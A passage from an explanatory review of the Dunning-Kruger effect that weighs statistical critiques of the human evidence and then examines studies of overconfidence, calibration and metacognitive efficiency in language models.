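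However, the fit depends on implausibly large errors. The model matches the curve only if the random errors have a standard deviation of about 30 points, but the standard deviation of the students' actual errors was about 13. When Magnus and Peresetsky used a more standard estimation method, they got a realistic 12.7, but the model then fitted the higher grades less well. With errors of that size, a student with a grade of 60 would rarely reach the limit at 100. The limits probably matter for people near the ends of a scale, but they do not seem to produce most of the pattern in this exam, where the average grade was about 40.

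### How much comes from luck on the test

Errors in people's self-estimates and errors in the test's measurement of their ability can both weaken the correlation between self-estimates and scores. A student who makes several unlucky guesses scores below her ability, and her self-estimate will look too high if she doesn't know that the guesses were wrong. McIntosh and Della Sala call it "double-dipping" to use one score both to sort people by ability and to calculate their error, because the same bad luck then puts a person in the bottom group and inflates their apparent overestimate.

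Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, repeated the comparison and tested variables that might link low scores to inflated estimates, as poor insight would, but found none that did. When they statistically removed either regression or the better-than-average effect, the errors of low and high scorers became equally large. According to Ehrlinger and colleagues, correcting for the unreliability of the tests also removed much of the misestimation in Krueger and Mueller's data.

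Ehrlinger and colleagues, who included Kruger and Dunning, tried the same correction on a real course exam. They asked 124 psychology students to estimate their results as they finished. Students in the bottom quarter were at the 15th percentile but put themselves at the 61st. The researchers used a second exam five weeks later to measure how reliable the results were, and students' ranks on the two exams correlated at .52.

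The correction divides the slope of estimated rank on actual rank by this reliability. It reduced the bottom quarter's overestimate only from 49 percentile points to about 44. The original slope was roughly .17, judging by the averages of the top and bottom quarters, so nearly doubling it still left it far below the slope of 1 that perfectly accurate estimates would give. The correction made more difference to the top quarter's estimates of their raw scores, removing almost all of a small underestimate.

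A debating tournament gave a similar result. The judges' scores were more reliable, at .85, and the correction reduced the bottom quarter's overestimate from 2.0 to 1.9 points. Nearly all scores fell between 22 and 27. Debaters in the bottom quarter also thought they had won 59% of their matches, when they had won 22%.

Another solution is to sort people by a different measure. Dunning cites a study by Feld and colleagues, who grouped economics students by their grades in earlier courses and looked at their estimates for a new exam. The pattern was somewhat weaker but still appeared.

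These results show that luck on the test is only part of the explanation. They don't show that low scorers have less insight than others, because people's misjudgements of themselves still weaken the correlation after all the luck is removed. McIntosh and Della Sala illustrate this with height and weight. Both can be measured precisely, yet the tallest people are less extreme in weight than in height.

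The average self-rating also depends on how difficult the task seems. Ehrlinger and colleagues describe experiments by Burson, Larrick and Klayman, who gave people tasks that looked either easy or hard. After the hard ones, people of every skill level thought they had done worse than their peers, so the low scorers were quite accurate and the high scorers far too modest. This pattern matches the third row of the earlier table, where the average self-rating is 35.

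Ehrlinger and colleagues objected that Kruger and Dunning's own tests were hard, since the bottom quarter in the puzzle study got only 3% right. But Burson and colleagues were writing about how hard a task seems, and a puzzle that nearly everyone gets wrong can still seem easy. Students who thought they had solved more than half of the puzzles evidently did not find them impossible. A better reply to Burson and colleagues is that students in the bottom quarter also overestimated their raw scores, which they could estimate without comparing themselves to anyone else.

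### Do low scorers judge with more error?

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, used two tests that regression to the mean and a general bias in self-ratings should not distort. Both tests start by fitting a straight line that relates people's self-ratings to their measured ability.

One is the Glejser test, which checks for unequal error spread. The researcher measures how far each person's self-rating lies from the line, in either direction, and checks whether these distances shrink as ability rises. They should shrink if low scorers judge themselves with more error than high scorers do.

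The other test is for curvature. *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure, 2025) states the prediction as a stronger correlation between real and self-assessed ability among more able people. The relation should then be nearly flat among low scorers and steeper among high scorers.

Gignac and Zajenkowski compared the measured intelligence of 929 people with their ratings of their own intelligence. People's distance from the line fitted to these data was almost unrelated to their measured intelligence (a correlation of –.05), so the self-ratings were about equally scattered at every level of ability. The relation between measured and self-rated intelligence was also linear.

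Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, blamed these results on how the researchers converted the ratings. Participants marked one of 25 boxes to show how they compared with other people, and the researchers turned the boxes into IQ scores from 40 to 160 in equal steps. Box 20 became an IQ of 135, the 99th percentile. Hiller thinks someone who marks that box more likely means about the 80th percentile, an IQ of about 112. In his view, the conversion hid errors among low scorers and exaggerated them among high scorers.

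The objection is weaker than it sounds, because equal steps only change the units. A fitted line adjusts to the units, so the original box numbers would have given the same results on both tests. Hiller's suggestion of unequal steps could change the results, since it would bring the extreme boxes closer to the middle. *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect*, a reply to him, reports a reanalysis with his conversion that again found no evidence for the hypothesis. Hiller also recommended asking for percentiles directly, which would avoid guessing what people meant by a box.

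Later work with similar aims has found little evidence of the effect. The subtitle of Gignac (2024), *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, describes it as having a "negligible influence on a limited segment of the population". *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity*, also from 2024, examined both absolute and relative self-assessments.

Equal scatter does not prove equal insight, though. Suppose people who know nothing about their ability all give the same polite answer, slightly above average. Their ratings would lie close together, and the test of error spread would make them look like good judges. The curvature test could detect this, because their ratings would stay flat while their abilities varied. The straight line in Gignac and Zajenkowski's data is therefore the more informative of their two results.

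A single rating per person also gives little information about whether they can tell their good answers from their bad ones. Kruger and Dunning tried to measure this in the puzzle study by having students mark each of their ten answers as right or wrong. Untrained students in the bottom quarter judged only 3.5 of their answers correctly, while the top quarter judged nearly all of theirs correctly.

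This measure of how accurately students mark their own answers right or wrong mostly reflects the test score itself. A student with no insight who marks all ten answers "right" judges every one correctly if she solved them all, and none correctly if she solved none. This dependence on the score also makes Kruger and Dunning's statistical evidence for the dual burden hard to interpret. They found that students who were poor at this marking overestimated themselves more, even among students with equal scores. But if a student has solved nothing, the number of answers she wrongly marks as right is the same as her overestimate.

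Having students mark other people's grammar tests avoids that problem. The marks given by the bottom quarter of students correlated at .37 with the real scores, compared with .66 for the top quarter. This is better evidence that low scorers judge with more error, but marking a grammar test requires much the same skill as taking one, so the exercise partly measured that skill again.

McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, had 151 current and former university students solve visual puzzles and rate their confidence in each of 90 answers. They measured skill separately, with 48 earlier puzzles, so that they didn't use the same answers to calculate both skill and error in self-estimates. Less skilled people still overestimated themselves more, with a correlation of –.57 between skill and error in estimated rank.

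Low scorers were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but only by as much as their weaker grasp of the puzzles would predict. Someone who is guessing can't know which guesses were lucky. Once McIntosh and colleagues allowed for this, low scorers used the information they had as well as anyone else. They were also less confident than high scorers.

### A model of how people estimate their score

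Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, modelled how people might estimate their own performance to try to determine whether low and high performers have equal insight into it. In their model, people judge whether each answer was right, with some chance of error, and combine these judgements with what they already believed about their ability.

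Mistakes of this kind create the pattern even if everyone makes them equally often. Suppose everyone taking a ten-question test misjudges one in five of their own answers. On average, a person with 3 right answers recognises 2.4 of them and mistakes 1.4 of the 7 wrong ones for right, so they estimate their score at 3.8. A person with 9 right answers estimates 7.4. The low scorer overestimates and the high scorer underestimates, although they are equally good at judging an answer.

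Prior beliefs have a similar effect. If people expect to do fairly well, and sensibly give that expectation some weight, low scorers will overestimate their performance. Jansen and colleagues regard this as a psychological explanation because it is about how people reason, but it doesn't involve any special deficit in low scorers.

The dual-burden version of the model also assumes that low scorers misjudge more of their answers. If the person with 3 right answers misjudged two in five, they would estimate their score at 4.6 instead of 3.8. Across the whole range of scores, the curve is flatter at the bottom than it would be without this assumption.

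To see which shape was correct, Jansen and colleagues repeated Kruger and Dunning's grammar and logic studies with about 4,000 people in each. The version in which low scorers misjudge more answers fitted the data better. An earlier paper from the same project, *Modeling the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, had found only weak support for that version.

Dunning presents the 2021 result as confirmation of his theory. McIntosh and Della Sala reply that the advantage was slight and confined to the extreme ends of the ability range. When Jansen and colleagues plotted their data by quarters, as Kruger and Dunning had, the two versions looked the same. Both sides can be right, because a study with thousands of participants can detect a real difference in insight that explains very little of the pattern in Kruger and Dunning's plot.

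This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Gignac and Zajenkowski's. A slight bend at the ends of the range is hard to detect in a sample of 929 people, and rating one's intelligence in general is a different task from estimating one's score on a test just finished.

### Does lack of skill cause the lack of insight?

The training experiment is still the most direct evidence on this question, because Kruger and Dunning chose at random who would be trained. Regression toward the mean cannot explain why trained students lowered their estimates while untrained students with similarly poor scores did not. Learning to solve the puzzles helped students see that they had failed.

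It is less clear how far this applies to other tasks. In one puzzle, students saw four cards showing A, 7, B and 4, and had to choose which to turn over to test a rule. The rule was that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. The answer is A and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule. Many people choose A and 7, an answer that seems just as obvious.

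There are 15 ways to choose at least one card, so blind guessing would solve about 0.7 puzzles out of ten. The bottom quarter averaged 0.3, so they were probably following a wrong rule rather than guessing, and the training replaced it with the right one.

Dunning describes the same situation with compound interest. At 5% a year, £100 grows to £265 in 20 years, but people who add £5 for each year get £200 and are quite sure of it. People without a theory of how interest works are more aware that they don't know. He concludes that the pattern is strongest when people hold systematic misconceptions.

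McIntosh and Della Sala accept that wrong rules can cause real overconfidence, but they disagree with Dunning about how common such cases are. Lack of skill alone is not enough to cause overconfidence, because someone who knows they lack the right rule has no reason to feel confident.

McIntosh and colleagues argue that insight did not cause the pattern at all in their own experiment. Their path analysis divided the relation between skill and estimation error into parts that pass through other measurements. For estimated rank, the part through test performance was –.69, and the part through insight and general confidence was +.15, which slightly weakened the pattern. McIntosh, Fowler and colleagues (2019), in *Wise Up*, had reached a similar conclusion with simple tasks such as pointing at a dot and remembering where it had been.

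Their claim that this refutes the dual burden is too strong. Estimation error is the estimate minus performance, so a large negative path through performance is partly built into the arithmetic, as is the slope in Kruger and Dunning's plot. The analysis also assumes that insight has the same effect on everyone. If the dual burden is real, better insight should lower the estimates of people who did badly and raise the estimates of people who did well, and these opposite effects could largely cancel. An analysis that let the effect of insight vary with performance would be a fairer test.

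The same experiment gives stronger support for the idea that a general bias determines whether low or high performers appear worse at judging themselves. On average, people overestimated their rank but underestimated their scores, perhaps because they had improved with practice without noticing. The lowest performers made the largest errors about rank, as usual, but the highest performers made the largest errors about scores.

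Dunning's strongest example from outside the laboratory is a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation. Of the 36 who failed, only three realised it at the time. The example doesn't rely on percentiles, but it also doesn't show that the students who failed were worse judges of their own performance than those who passed. If nearly everyone in the class expected to pass, nearly everyone who failed would be wrong, regardless of how well they could judge themselves.

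After watching a video of their own performance, 17 of the 36 recognised that they had failed. The 14 who changed their minds apparently knew enough to spot their mistakes but had not noticed them at the time. The other 19 still did not see that they had failed, as one would expect of people who don't know what correct resuscitation looks like.

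## Studies that report a Dunning-Kruger pattern in language models

Researchers have looked for the Dunning-Kruger pattern in language models by comparing weak models with strong ones, and by comparing one model's results in its weak and strong subjects. They usually subtract accuracy from confidence and relate the difference to accuracy. As with people, this method can produce the pattern even when the self-assessments of weak and strong performers are equally good.

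### Six models and 37 programming languages

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) reports both comparisons. The study tested six models, ranging from Mistral, with 7 billion parameters, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Most languages had 1,000 questions, but some rare ones had far fewer, with as few as 90 for Ceylon.

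The researchers measured *absolute confidence* by having a model give a number from 0 to 1 with each answer. They measured *relative confidence* by showing it two questions at a time and asking which it was more confident of answering. They turned these choices into a score for each question with Elo, the chess rating system, and with the similar TrueSkill system.

Weaker models such as Mistral and Phi-3 overestimated their performance, while GPT-4o's confidence was closer to its accuracy. Individual models were also more overconfident in programming languages where they did badly, such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon, than in Python or JavaScript. This difference between languages was least clear for Mistral and Phi-3, which did badly and were overconfident in almost all of them.

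The researchers accept that the effect might be purely statistical, citing Magnus and Peresetsky's argument about people. They also consider cognitive causes, which people and models might or might not share. They call for more research into the cognitive explanations but do not test the statistical one.

### Why relative confidence can't measure overconfidence

In the Elo system, every question starts with 1,000 points. When the model picks one question over another, the chosen question gains as many points as the other loses. The average therefore stays at 1,000, however able or confident the model is.

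The researchers then rescaled the ratings so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1. If the ratings spread evenly around their average, the new average is .5. An uneven spread would shift the average, but only because of where the most extreme questions lie. A model that predicts it will get everything right and one that predicts it will get everything wrong can have identical relative confidence if they rank the questions in the same order of difficulty.

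Suppose three models all have an average relative confidence of .5:

| Accuracy | Relative confidence | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| .4 | .5 | +.1 |
| .6 | .5 | –.1 |
| .8 | .5 | –.3 |

The weakest model seems overconfident and the strongest seems far too modest, although a relative confidence of .5 doesn't measure how well any of them expects to do. In the paper's plot of the six models, the lines for relative confidence and actual performance cross, which the researchers take as a sign that stronger models may be underconfident. But rescaling alone would make the lines cross if some models scored below the middle of the scale and others above it.

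Relative confidence could still reflect differences between languages if questions from all 37 were ranked together, but it is unclear whether they were. Even then, a score of .3 would not be a prediction of 30% accuracy, so subtracting accuracy from it would have no clear meaning. Absolute confidence avoids this problem, and the case for a real pattern depends on it.

### What the reported correlations measure

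The paper's main tables use "overestimation" to mean absolute confidence minus relative confidence, rather than confidence minus accuracy. This measure's rank correlation with accuracy is .775.

In a Dunning-Kruger pattern, overestimation should be greatest where accuracy is lowest, so the two should correlate negatively. The researchers write in one passage that overestimation is higher for "models and domains that are more high performing", but they write the opposite in the abstract.

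The positive correlation may have a harmless explanation. If relative confidence averages about .5 everywhere, the difference rises and falls only with absolute confidence. The correlation would then mean that the models report more confidence where they are more accurate, as they should.

The same doubt applies to a later experiment, in which the researchers gave models extra training in particular programming languages. The correlation was .921 for models trained on a single language. The researchers interpret this as a stronger Dunning-Kruger effect, but it could equally mean that training brought the models' confidence closer to their accuracy.

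The paper also reports the same correlations and p-values for its comparison between languages as for its comparison between models. The p-value for the rank correlation is about .00000002, which fits 37 languages but is impossible for six models. Six models can be ranked in only 720 orders, so even a perfect rank correlation would have a p-value of 2/720, or about .003. The figures for models were probably copied by mistake from those for languages, which leaves the claim about weaker models without a usable correlation. The same three correlations also appear as the baseline for the training experiment, although that experiment used different questions and only eight languages.

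### Personas, paraphrases and repeated samples

Because six models are a small sample, the researchers created more "participants" by assigning personas to the models, sampling their answers with more randomness, and wording the prompt in ten different ways. The rank correlations ranged from .712 to .821, and the researchers concluded that the effect was present in every version.

Copies of one model are not independent participants, because they share the same training and mostly know and miss the same things. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, asked GPT-4o the same 10,000 yes-or-no questions six times. It was right all six times or wrong all six times on 92.3% of them. That test used the least random setting, so answers would vary more in the code study, but repeated runs there would still come from one model. Such runs can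 show how stable the model's results are, but not whether weaker models overestimate themselves more than stronger ones.

Chance differences between repeated runs of the same model can also create a Dunning-Kruger pattern, just as luck on a test can when people are studied. If two runs both average 80% confidence but score 62% and 58%, the second looks more overconfident, even though the scores differ only by chance.

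Personas may produce larger differences, but these are hard to interpret because a model playing a beginner may give worse answers and state lower confidence as part of the role.

### Five models compared with people

Sun and colleagues created their questions by combining facts from Wikidata, an online database, so that models would have to work out the answers instead of recalling them. They asked five models how likely each answer was to be correct. They also gave 2,000 of the questions to people recruited online, who answered ten each and had a financial incentive to report their confidence honestly.

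The table covers those 2,000 questions. The gradient is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, per one-point change in stated confidence.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence | SD of confidence | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | 60 points | 4.3 points | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | 26 points | 5.6 points | 2.65 |
| o1 | 81% | 96% | 15 points | 4.8 points | 2.61 |
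| Llama 3.1 | 62% | 85% | 24 points | 11.3 points | 1.55 |
| Llama 3.2 | 62% | 95% | 33 points | 7.5 points | 0.42 |
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 points | 20.3 points | 0.52 |

People were about as accurate as GPT-4o but much less overconfident. This is the study's clearest result because it doesn't depend on relating overconfidence to accuracy. People also put their chances at 50:50 for nearly 35% of their answers, which models rarely did.

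The gap may be a different size on ordinary questions, though. The questions came from a method designed to expose false statements by language models, and GPT-3.5 did worse on them than random guessing would have. Such questions could be unusually misleading for models but not for people.

Among the models, overconfidence was greatest for GPT-3.5, the least accurate, and smallest for o1, the most accurate. But four of the five had almost the same average confidence, so the differences in their overconfidence come almost entirely from differences in accuracy. The same pattern would appear if every model reported 95% confidence in every answer. There were too many questions for chance to explain the pattern, so the models' confidence does fail to reflect how accurate they are, but this is as true of the strong models as of the weak ones. Overconfidence also does not always fall as models improve.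 Barkan and colleagues found a steady fall only among the Claude models.

Sun and colleagues base their Dunning-Kruger claim mainly on the gradient relating accuracy to confidence, which would be 1 for a well-calibrated model. When GPT-4o's confidence falls by 10 points, its accuracy falls by about 26 points. The model is therefore more overconfident when it is less sure, whereas people become less overconfident as they become less sure. Sun and colleagues call this contrast "a stark manifestation of the Dunning-Kruger effect" and suggest that a model cannot detect what is missing from its training data.

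This analysis sorts one model's answers by confidence, whereas Kruger and Dunning sorted people by their scores. The analysis also gives the strongest models some of the steepest gradients, and so some of the largest supposed Dunning-Kruger effects. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes the result as an "inverted" Dunning-Kruger pattern.

### What random error does to the gradient

Psychologists once had two sets of findings that seemed to contradict each other. People looked overconfident when their judgements were sorted by stated confidence, but underconfident when the judgements were sorted by the actual probability of the event. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies, found both results in the same data, and showed that random error in people's estimates can produce both.

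Suppose someone has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly in one third of a test, a 75% chance in another third and a 90% chance in the rest. When asked how confident she is, she states her exact chance half the time and picks one of the three numbers at random the other half. Her confidence averages 75% and she answers 75% of the questions correctly, so she has no overall bias.

| | 60% | 75% | 90% |
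|---|---|---|---|
| Share she gets right when she states this confidence | 67.5% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Average confidence she states when this is her real chance | 67.5% | 75% | 82.5% |

When she states 90%, she is right 82.5% of the time, so she looks overconfident. But on questions where she has a 90% chance of being right, she states 82.5% on average, so she looks underconfident.

Her accuracy rises by 15 points as her stated confidence rises by 30, so her gradient is 0.5, almost the same as the 0.52 that Sun and colleagues found for people. Random error in otherwise sound judgements could therefore explain the human gradient, but not the overall overconfidence of 4 points.

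It cannot explain the models' steep gradients. If *V* is the variance of someone's well-calibrated judgements and *E* is the variance of the independent error they add when stating them, the gradient is

*V* / (*V* + *E*)

This is never above 1. Any random error in GPT-4o's estimates would have flattened its gradient, so without that error the gradient would be even steeper than 2.65.

A better explanation is that the models use too narrow a range of numbers. The correlation between confidence and correctness was about .30 for GPT-4o and .22 for people, but people's confidence varied nearly four times as much. If GPT-4o's estimates kept their relative positions but were as spread out as people's, its gradient would be only about 0.73. GPT-4o therefore had at least as much information about which of its answers were wrong as people had about theirs, but it lowered its stated confidence only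 slightly, say from 95% to 90%.

The human correlation may also be too low because it combines hundreds of people, and one person's 70% may mean the same as another's 90%. Such differences would weaken the correlation and flatten the gradient even if each person used the scale consistently. Each model's figures come from a single respondent, so a fairer comparison would first adjust the human data for each person's general level of confidence.

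### The hard-easy effect

The woman in the example is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the *hard-easy effect*. This effect involves differences between questions or tests, whereas the Dunning-Kruger pattern involves differences between people, but the same statistical problems affect both.

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, examined how much of the effect remains after correcting for two of these problems, the limits of the scale and luck on the test. To correct for luck, they used half of each test to measure difficulty and the other half to measure overconfidence.

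| Correction | Change in overconfidence per 10-point rise in accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | –6.3 points |
| Ends of the scale | –4.1 points |
| Luck | –4.2 points |
| Both | –2.0 points |

The last figure is not statistically different from zero. Juslin and colleagues warn that errors in the two corrections could add up. Harvey (1997) had made a more basic objection, that researchers who explain overconfidence by random error seem to mean something different by "overconfidence" from what psychologists had set out to explain.

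Juslin and colleagues also found that overconfidence depends on how the questions are chosen. It averaged only 1 point across 35 sets of questions drawn at random from a defined population, such as all large German cities, but 9 points across 95 sets that researchers had selected in other ways. This is another reason not to treat the overconfidence in Sun and colleagues' study as typical.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found a hard-easy effect in models. They told 11 models a person's sex and minimum age, then asked them to guess the age at death and state the chance that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the real chance from official US life tables, so a model's score did not depend on lucky guesses.

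The models stated an average chance of 34.2% that their guesses were within one year of the right answer, when the real chance was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated an average of 80.5% when the real chance was 92.0%. Part of this pattern may arise because a stated chance can't go below 0% or above 100%.

The models differed in how well they adjusted their confidence to difficulty. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rose as questions got harder. On their measure, 0 means confidence falls as much as it should and 1 means it doesn't fall at all. DeepSeek-R1 scored .053 and Claude Haiku 3 scored .996. Models sold as reasoning models averaged .168, and the others averaged .732.

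These differences had little to do with the models' test scores, because all 11 models averaged between 48.4% and 54.5%. Claude Haiku 3 averaged 79.8% confidence and a score of 53.0%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 53.4% confidence and a score of 53.8%, so two models with nearly the same score differed by 27 points in overconfidence.

Kruger and Dunning asked students how they ranked against other students, but none of these studies asked models how they rank against other models. A model that overestimates its score might not overestimate its rank. According to *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008), on difficult tasks people overestimate their scores but wrongly believe that they did worse than others.

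### What remains of the pattern

The high absolute confidence in the code study still needs an explanation. Chance typically moves a model's accuracy by less than 2 percentage points on 1,000 questions, as for COBOL, and by only about 5 on Ceylon's 90. Bad luck on the test would therefore not explain why a model is far more confident than accurate in these languages. Such overconfidence is a problem for anyone who relies on the model's answers about COBOL, whether or not the model judges itself less well there than in Python.

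Newer models can be just as overconfident on tasks they do badly. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 43% confidence when naming who wrote each text and was right 5% of the time. Claude models understated their confidence on the same task.

Much of this pattern may come from each model's habitual level of confidence. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on guessing authors' ages. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 5.2, while Claude Fable 5's averaged 67.7. Stated confidence identified the model much better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. If a model states nearly the same number on every test, its overconfidence will depend mainly on how hard the test is. A model's habit can also affect its calibration more than its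 ability does. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated.

The Dunning-Kruger explanation also requires models to be worse at telling right answers from wrong ones where they lack skill. Measures of discrimination can test this without subtracting accuracy from confidence. The evidence so far is mixed. Across Sun and colleagues' 10,000 questions, the correlation between confidence and correctness was .12 for GPT-3.5 and .27 for the more accurate GPT-4o. But two models with almost equal accuracy also differed, with correlations of .09 for Llama 3.2 and .28 for Llama 3.1.

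*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) compares two standard tests with a set of specialist medical questions:

| Model | Accuracy, standard tests | AUROC, standard tests | Accuracy, specialist test | AUROC, specialist test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% and 93.5% | 0.87 and 0.65 | 57.5% | 0.61 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% and 92.0% | 0.46 and 0.53 | 30.5% | 0.49 |

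Qwen's results offer some support for the explanation, but Kimi's do not, because its confidence was no better than guessing at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, even on tests where it got more than 90% right. These figures are also imprecise because each test had 200 questions, and Qwen's 0.87 depends on only 11 wrong answers.

The code study's data could provide a better test. Researchers could use half of each language's questions to measure accuracy and the other half to measure overconfidence, using only absolute confidence. This would remove the effect of luck, though with so many questions it would probably change little. They could then check whether each model's AUROC is lower in the languages where the model is weak. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions would also lower AUROC, so programming tasks would be better, because a model is unlikely to write a working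 program by chance.

Researchers could test whether lack of skill is the cause by training a model in some randomly chosen languages, much as Kruger and Dunning trained half their students in logic. If AUROC rose more in the trained languages than in the others, learning the language would have helped the model recognise its mistakes. If only accuracy rose and confidence stayed the same, the model would be less overconfident but no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

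## Confidence rated question by question

Many Dunning-Kruger studies ask people for one overall estimate of their score, then subtract the actual score from it. *The future of metacognition research* points out that this difference can't distinguish a general tendency to guess high from poor insight. Researchers can separate the two by asking for a confidence rating after every answer and analysing each person or model individually. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started this line of work on language models with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, in which a model proposed an answer and then gave the probability that it was true.

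### Separating insight from skill

In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) call discrimination *metacognitive sensitivity*. They define *metacognitive efficiency* as how good someone's discrimination is given their skill at the task.

Their way of measuring efficiency comes from signal detection theory. It applies to tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. The theory supposes that each sentence produces some internal evidence, a number that tends to be higher for positive sentences. The numbers for positive and negative sentences form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is called *d′* ("d-prime"):

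d′ = z(hit rate) – z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the subject calls positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it calls positive. The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations. A subject who classifies 75% of each kind correctly has a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 25%, so d′ is 0.67 + 0.67, or about 1.35.

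Now imagine an ideal observer who uses all the evidence behind each choice when rating confidence. *Meta-d′* is the d′ that this observer would need to produce the subject's actual ratings. Both measures have the same units, so researchers can divide one by the other:

efficiency = meta-d′ / d′

A ratio of 1 means the ratings use all the evidence behind the answers, and a ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of it is lost. The ratio can exceed 1 if the subject gets more information after answering.

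In the following invented example, two models each answer 200 two-choice questions and do equally well on both kinds:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 80% on all 200 | 90% on 100, 70% on 100 |
| Right answers | 150 | 85 and 65 |
| Expected calibration error | 5 points | 5 points |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| d′ | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Meta-d′ | 0 | 1.12 |
| Ratio | 0 | 0.83 |

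The models have the same accuracy, average confidence and calibration error. But someone who checked only the 100 answers to which Model B gave lower confidence ratings would find 35 of its 50 mistakes. Model A's ratings don't help in deciding which answers to check.

### Why discrimination rises with accuracy

Someone who guesses on every two-choice question can't do better than an AUROC of 0.5, however good their insight, because they can't know which guesses were lucky. More skilled people have more evidence to base their confidence on.

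The theory gives the highest AUROC that a subject can reach with accuracy *p*, if the questions are equally hard and the subject has no preference for either answer:

[Φ(√2 × z(*p*)) – *p*²] / [2*p*(1 – *p*)]

Here Φ reverses z, turning standard deviations back into a proportion.

| Accuracy | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible AUROC | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

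A model with 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.80 therefore makes worse use of its evidence than one with 75% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.71.

McIntosh and colleagues could tell from the ratio that low scorers on their puzzles used the information they had as well as anyone else. Performance correlated with meta-d′ at .66 but with the ratio at only –.13, which is not statistically different from zero.

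The ratio is not a perfect correction, though. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures and found that many depended strongly on task performance. Most also gave unstable results when the same people took the test again.

### Three models on three tasks

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied these measures to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models saw one sentence at a time and, depending on the task, judged whether it was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, or whether someone had removed a "the" from it. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. The sentiment task used 20,000 sentences and the others 10,000 each.

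| Task | Model | d′ | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

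DeepSeek's ratio was about 0.7 on both sentiment and missing words, so it used roughly the same share of its evidence in both tasks. Its AUROC fell from 0.80 on the first to 0.57 on the second because it had much less evidence about missing words, not because it lost much insight. The two measures can also give opposite rankings. For example, DeepSeek on sentiment had a higher AUROC than Mistral on speech or writing, but a lower ratio.

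Accuracy may not explain all of the difference in AUROC. The models used the full confidence scale only for sentiment, and coarser ratings create more ties, which also lowers AUROC.

All nine ratios were below 1, so none of the models was an ideal judge of its own answers. Still, *Metacognition in LLMs*, a 2026 review by Liu, Gani and colleagues, reports worse results overall, describing models' sensitivity and efficiency as weak to moderate.

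### Where the ratio breaks down

Dividing by d′ makes the ratio unreliable when d′ is small. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, gave a small Llama model 3,000 trivia questions twice, once with its parameters compressed to save memory and once at higher precision. In arts and literature, the ratio was 0.61 with compression, the lowest of four topics, and 1.54 without it, the highest. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.71 to 0.68, and the topics kept the same order on that measure.

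Chance may explain much of the swing in the ratio. In the same study, Cacioli compared the meta-d′ of two specially trained versions of the model on science questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from –0.46 to 0.42. An error of that size is large relative to d′, which is only about 0.5.

A more basic objection is that the ratio doesn't suit open questions, such as trivia, because they have no two fixed alternatives to tell apart. Researchers can use "right" and "wrong" as the alternatives, but then d′ and meta-d′ come from the same table of confidence and correctness. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, explains that this keeps the ratio near 1 however well the model judges its own answers, and that departures from 1 mostly reflect the shape of the confidence distributions. Researchers can avoid this by turning multiple-choice questions into two-choice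 ones, as in a method Liu and colleagues describe.

Cacioli instead measured how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once the confidence is known:

I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

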